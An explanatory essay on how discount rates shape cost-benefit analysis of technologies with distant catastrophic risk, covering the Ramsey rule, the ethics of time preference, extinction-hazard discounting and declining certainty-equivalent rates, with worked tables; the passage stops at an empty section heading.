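# Discount rates and cost-benefit analysis of technologies that carry catastrophic risk

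## What a discount rate does to a distant catastrophe

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down a future gain or loss to compare it with one today. Governments use discount rates in cost-benefit analysis, which compares a project's costs and benefits to society in money terms. The choice of rate matters far more than it does for most projects when a technology pays off within a few years and carries a small chance of disaster a century or two later, because the rate alone can determine whether the estimated benefits exceed the costs. Economists have faced this problem in climate policy and nuclear waste storage, and more recently in models of when to deploy advanced AI.

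The UK government's appraisal manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), describes a typical procedure. Officials draw up several options, one of which must be "business as usual", and estimate the costs and benefits of each for society as a whole, whichever department is paying. They take out inflation. They discount whatever comes later, then subtract the discounted costs from the discounted benefits. The result is the net present value, or NPV, and an option with an NPV above zero brings more than it costs. (The manual also asks officials to weigh effects that nobody can price, so a positive NPV does not decide the matter on its own.)

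Before adding the harm from a possible catastrophe to this sum, an analyst must adjust it for the probability that the catastrophe happens and for how far in the future it would happen.

### Pricing a loss that is unlikely and far away

Economists deal with the uncertainty by using expected value, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 1-in-100 chance of losing $1 trillion has an expected value of $10 billion. The actual loss will be either $1 trillion or nothing, and $10 billion is the average over many imagined repetitions. The relevant probability is the change the project makes. If a disaster has a 3% chance of happening anyway and a new technology raises that to 4%, the analyst attributes one percentage point to the technology.

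The usual explanation of discounting for delay starts from a bank account, as in the OECD's *Discounting*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis. If money safely earns a return of r a year, one euro becomes 1 + r euros after a year and (1 + r)^t euros after t years. A euro due in t years therefore has a present value of 1/(1 + r)^t euros, the amount one would have to bank today to have the euro on time. Gollier's *Discounting* (2024) calculates that, at 5%, a sure benefit of 100 is worth 95.24 today if it arrives in a year and 0.76 if it arrives in a century.

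Putting the two adjustments together gives

**PV = pL / (1 + r)^t**

where L is the loss, p its probability, t the number of years until it happens and r the discount rate. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the UK Treasury, write the same formula with "expected net benefits" on the top line.

The table below applies the formula to a $1 trillion loss that is certain to happen (p = 1). It includes a 7% rate because US regulatory guidance has long used that rate.

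| Discount rate | Present value, loss in 100 years | Present value, loss in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370 billion | $137 billion |
| 2% | $138 billion | $19 billion |
| 3% | $52 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 7% | $1.2 billion | $1.3 million |

The present value of an uncertain loss is its discounted value multiplied by its probability. At a 7% discount rate, a 1-in-100 chance of losing a trillion dollars in 200 years has a present value of about $13,000. A government that applied this rate over the full 200 years would pay no more than that today to remove the risk.

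The numbers fall so fast because discounting compounds. The present value of a future loss halves with every 70 years of delay at a 1% rate, and with every 10 years at 7%. Small differences between rates compound too. Raising the rate from 1% to 3% makes the present value of a loss about 7 times smaller if the loss is a century away, and about 50 times smaller if it is two centuries away. Freeman and Groom call long-term appraisals "hypersensitive" to the rate for this reason, and add that nobody can estimate the right rate without error.

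Arguments about catastrophic risk usually give more attention to the probability of disaster than to the discount rate. Yet a one-in-three chance of a disaster a century from now, discounted at 7% a year, has about the same present value as a one-in-a-thousand chance discounted at 1%. People who argue at length over whether a risk is 1% or 2%, and then adopt a standard discount rate without examining it, may be arguing over the smaller of the two uncertainties.

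Discounting has a sensible basis. Gollier points out that if a safe investment returns 4% a year, it makes no sense to put the same money into a safe project that returns less, even to help people in the future, because the investment would leave them better off. For a catastrophe, this argument also assumes that someone will make the alternative investment and leave it alone for a hundred years, and that the investment will survive. A fund of $1.2 billion growing at 7% a year could pay out a trillion dollars a century from now, but the money would be of little use if the disaster had destroyed the economy the fund was invested in.

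### The Ramsey rule

The bank account takes r as given. Economists who want to work out r from what a society values generally start from the Ramsey rule, which goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1928 model of how much a nation should save:

**r = δ + ηg**

The growth rate, g, is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. With η = 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone who consumes half as much, and with η = 2 it is worth four times as much. Pure time preference, δ, is the rate at which wellbeing itself is discounted only because it comes later.

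Gollier uses a thought experiment to explain why growth and η are multiplied. Croesus consumes twice as much as John, and a policy would take one dollar from John and give x dollars to Croesus. Gollier asks how large x must be for people to accept the policy if they don't know which of the two men they will be. He supposes that they settle on four dollars, which corresponds to η = 2. The choice is the same if John is alive today and Croesus is alive in 35 years, in an economy that grows at 2% a year, because consumption doubles in that time. A dollar given up today must then bring four dollars in 35 years, a return of about 4% a year, which is η times the growth rate g.

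An extra unit of consumption at date t is worth U′(C_t)/U′(C_0) units today, where C is consumption and U′ is marginal utility, the wellbeing that one more unit brings. If U′ is proportional to C^(−η) and C grows at the rate g, this ratio equals e^(−ηgt), which is the same as continuous discounting at a yearly rate of ηg. Time preference multiplies the ratio by e^(−δt), so the full discount rate is δ + ηg, which is the Ramsey rule. If people expect to become poorer, g is negative and the growth term lowers the rate, perhaps to below zero.

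HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the supplement to the Green Book, sets δ at 0.5%, η at 1 and g at 2%, so δ + ηg is 2.5%. It then adds 1% for what it calls catastrophic risk, for a total of 3.5%. The University of York (2026) reported in November that the government had since cut this headline rate to 3%. The catastrophic-risk allowance is easy to confuse with p in the present-value formula, which is the chance of the harm under appraisal. The allowance instead covers disruption that appraisals normally leave out, such as a natural disaster with no connection to the project.

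### Money, wellbeing and lives

In the British figures, ηg accounts for two of the rate's three and a half percentage points. This part discounts only money, because a dollar buys less wellbeing for a rich person than for a poor one, and the rule assumes that people in the future will be richer. Only δ makes their wellbeing count for less, and whether it should be above zero has long been disputed. Gollier sets δ to zero because he holds that nobody should count for less because they were born later, and he still arrives at a 4% rate for money.

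The distinction matters a great deal for catastrophes because much of what they destroy is life and health. To include deaths in a calculation done in dollars, economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million. Because the VSL is based on small risks, it doesn't put a price on anyone's certain death, and applying it to a disaster that might kill a large part of humanity is a big extrapolation.

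Analysts can discount a death a century away at a lower rate than other losses. HM Treasury's February 2026 guidance uses 1.5% for effects on life and health and 3.5% for other effects. The lower rate leaves out the wealth effect because an extra year of life does not bring less wellbeing when incomes rise. In *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a York Health Economics Consortium round-table discussion, the consultant Hayden Holmes observes that people cannot trade or save health as they can money, and that many would accept somewhat worse health now in return for better health in old age.

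Freeman and Groom would rather drop the separate health rate. They recommend that officials convert health into money in each future year and then discount the money as usual. If the price put on health rises by 2% a year, they say, this makes no material difference to the answer. A rough calculation bears them out. Take the VSL of $10 million and one death in 100 years, and for simplicity hold the rates constant throughout:

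- At 1.5%, the death has a present value of about $2.3 million.
- If the VSL grows by 2% a year it reaches about $72 million by the time of the death, and discounting that at 3.5% gives about $2.3 million again.
- If the VSL stays at $10 million and the analyst discounts it at 3.5% anyway, the result is about $320,000.

The last calculation is wrong, at least on the Treasury's assumptions. It discounts lives because incomes will grow, but leaves out the fact that richer people will pay more to stay alive. Over a century, this gives the death about a seventh of the weight it should have.

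### Preventing a harm and deploying a technology

So far this section has treated the catastrophe as a number without tying it to a decision. That number could be used in two quite different decisions, and the discount rate pushes them in opposite directions.

The discount rate can determine whether paying now to prevent a later harm is worthwhile. Iowa State University's *What are the implications of changing the discount rate for benefits analysis* gives the example of an environmental policy that costs industry $5 million today and brings $10 million of benefits from avoided deaths in 20 years. Those benefits are worth $6.7 million today at a 2% rate, so the policy passes, but only $2.6 million at 7%, so it fails. A high rate weakens the case for prevention because the cost comes now, at full value, while the benefit comes later and is discounted.

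However, 2% and 7% are far apart. The benefits would be worth $8.2 million at 1% and $5.5 million at 3%, so the policy passes at both rates. This fits the OECD chapter's view that arguments about the rate make only a minor practical difference over 10 to 30 years. The choice of rate matters more over longer delays.

The other decision is whether to deploy a technology whose benefits come soon and whose harm, if any, comes late. Here a high discount rate strengthens the case for going ahead, because it reduces the present value of the harm. Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth $10 billion today but add a 5% chance of a $1 trillion loss in 100 years, which is an expected loss of $50 billion before discounting. Suppose also that a separate safety programme would cost $10 billion today and remove a risk of the same size.

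| Discount rate | Present value of the expected loss | NPV of the safety programme | NPV of deploying the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $18.5 billion | +$8.5 billion | −$8.5 billion |
| 2% | $6.9 billion | −$3.1 billion | +$3.1 billion |
| 3% | $2.6 billion | −$7.4 billion | +$7.4 billion |
| 7% | $0.06 billion | −$9.9 billion | +$9.9 billion |

An analyst would fund the programme and reject the technology at 1%, but do the reverse at 2% or above. So a low discount rate does not favour every investment. The University of York presents the British cut to 3% as stronger support for lasting investments, which is right for a flood barrier or a hospital. But the same cut makes it harder to approve a project whose harms last longer than its benefits.

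A higher discount rate also shrinks benefits that arrive over time, but much less than it shrinks a distant loss. When the rate rises from 1% to 7%, the present value of a steady 20-year stream of benefits falls by about 40%, while that of a loss 100 years away falls by 99.7%. A technology that is also expensive to build can fail a cost-benefit test at low rates, because the late harm is still large in present value, and again at very high rates, because the discounted benefits no longer cover the construction cost.

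In the table, the verdict changes at a discount rate of about 1.6%. Iowa State University cites a 2018 survey in which 90% of experts were comfortable with a rate in the range of 1% to 3%. Two economists could therefore agree on every cost, benefit and probability but give a government opposite advice, even if each chose a rate that most of their colleagues would accept.

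## Ethical arguments for and against discounting the future

Much of the disagreement over the discount rate is about δ, the term in the Ramsey rule that discounts future wellbeing itself. People who disagree about δ have to argue about ethics because, unlike a growth forecast, a judgment about how much the death of someone born in 2150 should count today can't be checked against events.

### The case for zero

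Ramsey, for whom the Ramsey rule is named, thought δ should be zero. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. He still considered a positive rate later in the paper, and distinguished it from the discount rate for money, which depends on the interest people can earn.

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, compare two lives that are identical except that one starts later. If δ is 2%, a life that starts in 35 years counts half as much as one that starts today, which they regard as discrimination by date of birth. At the same rate, preventing one death now is worth as much as preventing about 20,000 deaths 500 years from now.

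In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked how much weight people today should give to harms that come much later, such as accidental deaths from escaped radiation. He and the economist Tyler Cowen returned to the question in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), where they imagine a 21-year-old who learns that she will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. Cowen and Parfit accept that distant effects are often less certain and that money can earn a return in the meantime, but an analyst can account for each of these directly. If a leak from a waste store is unlikely to kill anyone in 2300, the analyst should multiply the deaths by a low probability. If it is as likely to kill someone in 2300 as next year, Cowen and Parfit see no reason to count the later death for less.

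The philosopher John Broome takes roughly the same position as Ramsey. He accepts discounting future goods but holds that a given amount of wellbeing matters equally whenever someone enjoys it.

### Would zero demand too much saving?

The best-known objection is that a generation that gave equal weight to all later ones would have to live very poorly. In Ramsey's model, a nation should save until its yearly saving, multiplied by the wellbeing an extra pound of spending would add, equals the gap between its present wellbeing and the highest level it could ever reach. His example is a family that earns £500 a year and whose highest possible wellbeing is 8 units. Living on £200 brings 3 units, and at that point an extra pound adds a sixtieth of a unit. The family should therefore save £300, since 300 sixtieths equal the gap of 5 units. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would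 normally suggest.

Kenneth Arrow rejected a δ of zero because it could demand extreme sacrifice from the first generation. His argument in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995) drew on work by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. Suppose that only the first generation can invest, and that each unit it gives up brings a small benefit to every later generation for ever. If δ is zero, all generations count equally, so the infinite total gain outweighs the first generation's finite loss. A larger sacrifice is therefore always better, up to nearly all of its income.

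Arrow then assumed that every generation could invest on the same terms, which makes the best share of income to save 1/η, however productive the investment is. He cited estimates that put η at 1.5 or less, which implies saving two-thirds of income or more. He concluded that δ must be positive and tentatively suggested 1%. That value gives a discount rate for money of slightly under 3% if η is 1.5 and growth is 1.2% a year, or about 4% if growth is 2%.

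However, a δ of 1% does little to solve the problem Arrow raised. With time preference, the share of income saved in his model becomes (1 − δ/α)/η, where α is the return on capital. If α is 5% and η is 1.5, raising δ from zero to 1% cuts saving from 67% of income to 53%, which is still implausibly high. Reducing saving to 27% would require a δ of 3%.

The extreme figures come largely from the assumption that capital earns the same return however much of it people accumulate. In a standard growth model with diminishing returns and steady technical progress, a δ of zero and an η of 1 imply that a country should save a share of its income equal to the share that goes to the owners of capital, which is roughly a third. A higher η implies a lower saving rate. Ramsey also assumed that no misfortune would destroy the savings, and he called the neglect of wars and earthquakes the most serious gap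 in his analysis. People who expect a catastrophe have less reason to save in forms that it would destroy.

Cowen and Parfit reply more directly that someone who thinks the present generation should not have to suffer too much can limit its sacrifice without discounting the future. A discount rate also reduces the weight given to future harms that would cost almost nothing to prevent.

Arrow cites an after-dinner talk in which Ramsey said that the cooling of the world, discounted at compound interest, was worth almost nothing to him. Arrow took this as a sign that Ramsey accepted time preference when he was in a less moral mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) give a different reading from the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, who suggests that Ramsey was describing his own discount rate in the talk and the public's rate in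 his paper.

### Special obligations to the near

People generally think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Philosophers call this kind of reason agent-relative because it depends on who is acting. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen argues that such reasons can support a positive δ, since each generation is closer to its children than to people born centuries later. He thinks most moral philosophers favour a δ of zero because they have overlooked this. Arrow reaches a similar conclusion in his lecture, where he supposes that each generation recognises a duty to treat all generations equally but won't sacrifice itself completely to it.

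Parfit objected that special ties give no reason to discount grave harms. Mogensen finds the objection unconvincing, but it is strong when applied to dangerous technologies. A parent may pay for her own child's schooling rather than a stranger's, but she may not seriously harm the stranger to get the money. Similarly, special ties might excuse a generation from spending heavily to protect its distant descendants from an asteroid, but they are a much weaker excuse for imposing a new risk on those descendants for the sake of benefits now.

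A constant annual discount rate is also an odd way to describe how ties to descendants weaken. Most people would regard their descendants 500 and 750 years from now as equally remote, yet a δ of 1% gives the later group about a twelfth of the earlier group's weight.

### Should governments follow citizens' own choices?

Arrow and colleagues (1996), in *Intertemporal equity, discounting, and economic efficiency*, distinguish two ways to choose a discount rate. The prescriptive approach starts from ethics and usually ends with a low or zero δ. The descriptive approach starts from the returns and interest rates that people accept in markets. The best-known dispute in climate economics is between Nicholas Stern, who used a near-zero δ, and William Nordhaus, who used market-based rates.

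The descriptive approach has a democratic appeal. If citizens' saving reveals how they trade present against future consumption, it seems that economists should not overrule them. Robinson, in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, calls this the argument from consumer sovereignty and distinguishes it from the opportunity cost argument that public projects should earn at least as much as the private investments they displace.

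Consumer sovereignty is a weak argument when the people who will bear the harm are not yet born. A worker who saves little for retirement shows how she weighs her own present against her own future, but not how she would treat her great-grandchildren, who cannot express their preferences in today's market. Arrow makes a similar point about climate policy. Because the present generation decides and later ones feel the consequences, he treats the decision as a matter of moral obligation.

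It is also unclear which market rate to use. The US government's official rate was 10% from 1972 and 7% from 1992, both based on studies of corporate returns. But short-term Treasury bills earned about 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978, and Arrow argued that most of the difference was payment for risk that firms could not insure. People appear far less patient in experiments. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which adults discounted at an average of 33% a year, while economists typically use about 5% in models of the whole economy.

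The opportunity-cost argument is stronger, and someone who sets δ to zero can accept it, as Gollier does. Arrow accepts it too, but points out that most government revenue comes from taxes that reduce consumption more than investment, so the full private return is usually too high a standard. In *Discounting climate change* (2008), Dasgupta rejects both starting points and argues that analysts should derive discount rates from economic forecasts and a view of justice between people and across time.

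### Discounting money without discounting lives

Growth is a reason to discount money but not lives, as the Treasury's lower rate for health reflects. To see how the two rates fit together in general, let v be the value of a statistical life, and suppose that it grows at a rate h while analysts discount money at r. The present value of preventing one death in year t is then

**v(1 + h)^t / (1 + r)^t**

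which amounts to discounting lives at roughly r − h a year. If preventing a death adds the same wellbeing in any year, its price in money must rise at the rate at which an extra dollar loses value, which is ηg. The rate for lives is then δ + ηg − ηg, or simply δ. Someone who sets δ to zero can therefore discount money at 4% and lives not at all.

If the price of a life stays constant, h is zero and lives are discounted at the full money rate. The argument that a constant ratio of money to lives requires the same discount rate for both is therefore arithmetically correct. Its supporters add that discounting only money would lead to endless delay. Suppose that $1 million saves a life whenever a government spends it, and that money earns 3% a year. If the government waited a century, it would have $19 million and could save 19 people instead of one. If all lives count equally, it should wait,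 but the same reasoning applies a century later, so it never saves anyone.

This result holds only if the cost of saving a life stays at $1 million while everyone grows richer, the fund survives, and the rescue can wait. A regulator deciding whether to license a plant that might kill people in 2200 is choosing whether to allow a risk, not when to carry out a rescue.

The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Arden Rowell, in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits* (2007), defend discounting by arguing that agencies discount the money people would pay to avoid a risk, not the lives themselves. This argument works well for a worker who breathes in a carcinogen today and may die of it in 30 years, because the same person has the money and faces the risk. It works less well for people not yet born, because the present generation keeps the money and may not pass the proceeds on to them. Sunstein and Rowell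 accept that this raises a problem of fairness between generations, but they want governments to address it directly rather than by changing the discount rate.

*What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* points out that, even for money, the growth term is only right for very small changes in a person's wealth, so it can misvalue the losses from a catastrophe. Suppose consumption grows fourfold over 70 years, with η = 2, and a disaster then returns people to today's standard of living. The growth term values every unit they lose at a sixteenth of a unit today. But each successive unit lost reduces wellbeing by more as people become poorer, and the true loss of wellbeing is four times as large as this calculation implies.

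### Extinction hazard as a reason to discount

Many people who reject time preference still accept a small positive δ, because humanity may not be around to enjoy the future. Let M be the probability that humanity ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Humanity survives one year with probability 1 − M, two years with probability (1 − M)², and t years with probability (1 − M)^t. If u_t is the wellbeing of everyone alive in year t, provided that anyone is, the expected total is

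**Σ (1 − M)^t u_t**

So an impartial planner multiplies wellbeing by 1 − M for each year of delay. The equivalent δ is M/(1 − M), which is close to M when the hazard is small.

Discounting only for the chance that future people won't exist gives people in 2500 full weight if they do. Chichilnisky and colleagues derive this approach from an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being each person, provided that person's generation exists. Total expected welfare is finite if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and there are limits on how good or bad a life can be. This removes the infinite gain in Koopmans's argument, but it barely reduces the high saving rate. With a hazard of 0.1% and a 5% return, Arrow's model still implies saving about 65% of income.

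The risk of extinction also cannot justify a large δ unless one is very pessimistic. If the risk is a constant 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the next century, but at 1% a year it has only a 37% chance. The Treasury's 1% allowance for catastrophic risk also covers much smaller disruptions, so it is not an estimate of extinction risk alone. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a broader argument for discounting wellbeing to account for events that analysts' models leave out. The resulting rates are still usually lower than market rates.

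If the hazard differs from year to year, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − M₁)(1 − M₂)…(1 − M_t), and the average rate over those years depends on all of their hazards. The table compares a constant hazard of 0.2% with one that is 0.2% for a century and 0.02% after that.

| Delay | Weight on wellbeing, constant hazard | Weight on wellbeing, falling hazard | Average yearly rate, falling hazard |
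|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 82% | 82% | 0.20% |
| 200 years | 67% | 80% | 0.11% |
| 500 years | 37% | 76% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 years | 14% | 68% | 0.04% |

If people expect a hazard to fall, the discount rate based on it declines over time. Someone who expects better defences against asteroids and pandemics should therefore use a declining rate, while someone who expects increasingly dangerous technologies should use a rising one.

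Ramsey insisted on a constant rate because he feared that a varying one would make generations disagree. If everyone applied a high rate to their own next 50 years and a low rate afterwards, people in 1928 would compare 2000 with 2050 at the low rate, but people in 2000 would use the high one. A rate that falls because the hazard falls avoids this problem if the fall is tied to calendar dates. If the hazard drops in 2126, for example, people living then will also use the lower rate.

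### Does a higher risk of extinction weaken the case for preventing it?

Chichilnisky and colleagues consider natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and assume that human action barely affects the hazard. Growiec and Prettner apply similar mathematics to dangers that people create, including climate change and advanced AI. They conclude that the greater the threat of extinction, the less incentive people have to invest in avoiding it.

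In the model, each person has the same probability m of dying each year, whatever their age, and all of humanity has a probability M of dying out. People have no other source of impatience. How much they discount the future depends on whom they care about. The table gives the results for a constant population, with an illustrative m of 1.25%, or one death a year for every 80 people.

| Whose wellbeing counts | Yearly discount factor | Discount rate if M = 0.1% | Discount rate if M = 1% |
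|---|---|---|---|
| One selfish individual | (1 − M)(1 − m) | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| A family line, or society in the long run | 1 − M | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A birth makes up for each death in a family line, so individual mortality drops out of the discount rate, but extinction risk remains because no birth makes up for extinction. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" that passes on only about half of itself at each birth. In that case, individual mortality matters somewhat, but extinction risk still counts in full. In every case, extinction affects the discount rate because its date is uncertain. If everyone knew the date, the discount rate until then would depend only on individual mortality.

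Paradoxically, people who learn that M is higher than they thought discount the future more, so they invest less in anything with later benefits, including prevention. Growiec and Prettner offer this as one explanation for why societies spend so little on catastrophic risks. But they also say that politicians mostly act as if M were close to zero. If so, fear of extinction can hardly explain those politicians' current impatience. The effect is also small compared with people's other reasons for discounting. For someone who already discounts at 5% a year, raising the hazard from 0.1% to 1% adds less than one percentage point to that rate.

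In the model, the hazard M is constant and people cannot change it. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, that people would support spending they believed would lower the risk. How much this changes the result depends on how the spending works. If humanity's wellbeing is the same every year and the hazard is the only reason to discount, the expected future is worth 1/M years of present wellbeing. That is 1,000 years at a hazard of 0.1% and 100 years at 1%. The next table gives the gain from five kinds of spending in the same units.

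| What the spending achieves | Gain if M = 0.1% | Gain if M = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Raises wellbeing by 1% in every year, with no effect on the hazard | 10 years | 1 year |
| Cuts the hazard by 0.05 percentage points for good | 1,000 years | 5 years |
| Halves the hazard for good | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| Halves the hazard for one year | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Halves the hazard for one year, after which it is 0.1% in any case | 0.5 years | 5 years |

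Growiec and Prettner's conclusion clearly holds for spending that doesn't change the hazard. It also holds when the spending permanently lowers the hazard, because people who escape one danger still face the others. But the incentive can still be very large, even if it is smaller. At a 1% annual hazard, permanently halving the risk is worth a century of everyone's wellbeing.

If a measure cuts the risk of catastrophe for only one year, a higher annual risk means there is more risk to remove but less future to protect, and the two effects cancel out. If the risk is high now but will soon fall, a high risk instead strengthens the case for prevention. So belief in a high risk weakens that case mainly for people who also expect the risk to stay high.

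It can reverse for selfish people too. If an individual's annual risk of death from other causes (m) is 1.25%, permanently halving the annual catastrophe hazard (M) adds about 3 years to their life expectancy when M starts at 0.1%, and about 13 years when it starts at 1%. They would not live to see the distant future anyway, so a higher hazard takes away less of what they would gain from halving it.

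The same calculation applies to a technology that makes extinction more likely. If it permanently adds 0.05 percentage points to an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, humanity loses 333 expected years, but if the risk is already 1%, the loss is only about 5 years. Someone who expects humanity to die out fairly soon therefore has less reason to refuse the technology, unless the existing danger is temporary.

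## How uncertainty about growth and disaster changes the rate

The Ramsey rule requires a growth rate, and nobody knows how fast incomes will grow over the next two centuries. Using a single best guess usually gives too high a discount rate for distant events, because overestimating the rate lowers the present value by fewer dollars than underestimating it by the same amount raises it.

### Why the average rate is the wrong rate

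Suppose an analyst thinks the right rate for the next few centuries is either 1% or 7%, with equal odds, and wants to price a loss of $1 trillion that is certain to occur in 100 years. At the average rate of 4%, the loss has a present value of about $20 billion. But its present value is $370 billion at 1% and $1.2 billion at 7%, for an average of $185 billion.

In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Martin Weitzman (1998) argues for the second calculation, in which analysts average the discount factor across the possible rates. The discount factor, 1/(1 + r)^t, is the present value of a dollar received in t years. Analysts can then find the single rate that gives this average, which economists call the certainty-equivalent rate.

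| Delay | Discount factor at 1% | Discount factor at 7% | Average factor | Certainty-equivalent rate | Rate for one further year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 100 years | 0.370 | 0.0012 | 0.185 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 300 years | 0.051 | 0.0000000015 | 0.025 | 1.2% | 1.0% |

After a century the 7% scenario contributes almost nothing to the average, so the certainty-equivalent rate falls towards 1%. The last column gives the rate for delaying a payment by one more year. That rate approaches 1% sooner because the certainty-equivalent rate covers the whole delay, including the early years when the 7% scenario still mattered.

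The proof is short if one uses continuous compounding, which replaces 1/(1 + r)^t with e^(−rt). Let scenario j have probability p_j and rate r_j. The average discount factor is A(t) = Σ p_j e^(−r_j t), and the rate at which it shrinks at time t is

**R(t) = Σ w_j r_j, where w_j = p_j e^(−r_j t) / A(t)**

Each weight w_j is one scenario's share of the total present value. Scenarios with high rates lose share every year, and eventually the lowest rate has almost all the weight. At any date, R(t) falls at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the rates, so it falls faster when the plausible rates are more spread out.

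The certainty-equivalent rate eventually approaches the lowest possible rate, even if that rate is unlikely, but this can take centuries. If the 1% scenario has only a 5% chance, the certainty-equivalent rate is still 4.0% after 100 years and 2.0% after 300.

The argument also requires the uncertainty to last. If each year's rate were set by a separate coin toss between 1% and 7%, high and low years would mostly cancel out and the certainty-equivalent rate would stay at 3.9%. Newell and Pizer's *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) tested this on two centuries of US interest rates. A model in which rates wander without limit and one in which they drift back to an average fitted the history equally well, but they have different implications for the distant future. If people are confident about the rate for the next 50 years, for example, the decline begins only after that, when ordinary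 discounting has already shrunk the loss.

### Gollier's opposite result

An investor can compare a cost today with a later benefit by discounting the benefit back to today, or by working out what the money would have grown to by the later date if invested elsewhere. The two methods agree when the rate is known, but in *Maximizing the expected net future value as an alternative strategy*, Gollier (2003) showed that they can disagree when the rate is uncertain. Averaging future values gives a rate that rises with the delay, towards the highest possible one.

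A $10 billion programme that would prevent the trillion-dollar loss passes on Weitzman's method, because the benefit is worth $185 billion today. It fails on the future-value method. Invested for 100 years instead, the $10 billion would grow to $27 billion at 1% or about $8.7 trillion at 7%, and the average, about $4.4 trillion, is more than the loss. The discount rate implied by the future-value method is 4.4% over 10 years, 6.3% over 100 and 6.8% over 300.

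Gollier argued that Weitzman had given no economic reason to average at one date rather than the other, as *The long run discount rate controversy* (Gollier and Hammitt, 2014) explains. He did not want governments to adopt rising rates. Hepburn and Groom later showed that choosing some other date gives yet another schedule of rates.

The puzzle arises because both methods treat a dollar as equally valuable in every scenario. If capital earns 7% for a century, people who save sensibly will end up far richer than if it earns 1%, and an extra dollar will bring them much less wellbeing. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the disagreement in several papers, including a joint one in 2010, by weighting dollars by marginal utility. If people adjust their saving once they learn the rate, and δ is zero, then in each scenario

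**e^(−rt) = U′(C_t) / U′(C_0)**

Multiplying the programme's present value by U′(C_0) therefore gives exactly the same number as multiplying its future value by U′(C_t).

With η = 1, consumption grows 868-fold over the century in the 7% scenario. The programme's future loss in that scenario is $7.7 trillion, but each of those dollars is worth only 1/868 of a dollar today, so the loss comes to $8.8 billion, the same as in the present-value calculation. Weitzman's formula is exactly right in this case, and the rate declines for other values of η too.

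So Weitzman's recommendation survived, but with a different justification. The 868-fold rise in consumption also shows how much the result depends on assuming that whatever rate emerges will last forever. Gollier and Hammitt consider this assumption unrealistic, and point out that purely temporary shocks would give a flat schedule of discount rates. They accept declining rates but object to taking a specific schedule directly from Weitzman's formula, as they say the British Treasury did in 2003. They think analysts have to model how growth behaves over the long run.

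### Uncertain growth and survivable disasters

Uncertainty about growth adds a third term to the Ramsey rule. If yearly growth has an expected value of g and a standard deviation of σ, and each year's growth is independent of the last, the rate for a safe benefit is

**r = δ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ²**

The new term reflects the same caution that leads a household to save more when its income is insecure. Suppose η = 2 and people in the future are equally likely to consume half as much as people today or one and a half times as much. An extra dollar is worth four times as much to them as it is to people today in the first case, and 0.44 times as much in the second. The average is 2.2, even though average consumption is the same as today's.

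In practice the correction is small. Consumption growth in Western countries has had a standard deviation of about 3% a year, which with η = 2 lowers the rate by less than 0.3 percentage points at every horizon. The correction becomes large only if the uncertainty builds up over time, as it does when the long-run trend is unknown. With the same η and σ and δ = 0, a trend known to be 2% gives a rate of about 3.8% at every horizon. If the trend is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the rate starts at 3.8% but falls to 2.5% for a benefit in 100 years. If it is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, the 100-year rate is about 0.5%, and the rate for the very distant future is slightly below zero.

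Disasters can lower the rate for short delays too. The economist Robert Barro argued that America's record understates the danger, because other rich countries have suffered collapses that America happened to avoid. Gollier and Hammitt mention the loss of around 60% of GDP in Germany, Japan and France during the Second World War, and a 21% fall in Argentina between 1998 and 2002. Suppose each year carries a 1% chance that consumption halves for good. With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much after such a fall, so its expected value next year rises by about 3% (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.03). The safe rate therefore falls by about three percentage points. That could explain why US Treasury bills have earned much less than the roughly 4% that the simple Ramsey rule suggests.

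The risk of extinction raises the discount rate because there may be nobody to enjoy the benefit, but the risk of a collapse that leaves survivors lowers it because they would need the benefit more. An analyst who treats both as "catastrophic risk" and adds a percentage point to the rate may therefore adjust it in the wrong direction for one of them.

Gollier and Hammitt conclude that the rate for safe benefits should fall from around 4% for the near future to around 1% for the most distant. Lewandowsky, Freeman and Mann (2017), in *Harnessing the uncertainty monster*, get lower figures by simulation. They combined different values for δ and η with uncertainty about emissions, economic development and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, using a statistical model in which hotter years slow growth in warm countries. Their certainty-equivalent rate drops below 2% by 2100, and the rate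 for one further year is close to zero by then. Part of this decline comes from ethics rather than forecasting, since they gave 65% weight to a δ of zero and 35% to a δ of 3.15%. Averaging over moral views is more debatable than averaging over growth rates, because waiting will eventually show which growth forecast was right but not which moral view is.

### How closely can anyone pin down the rate?

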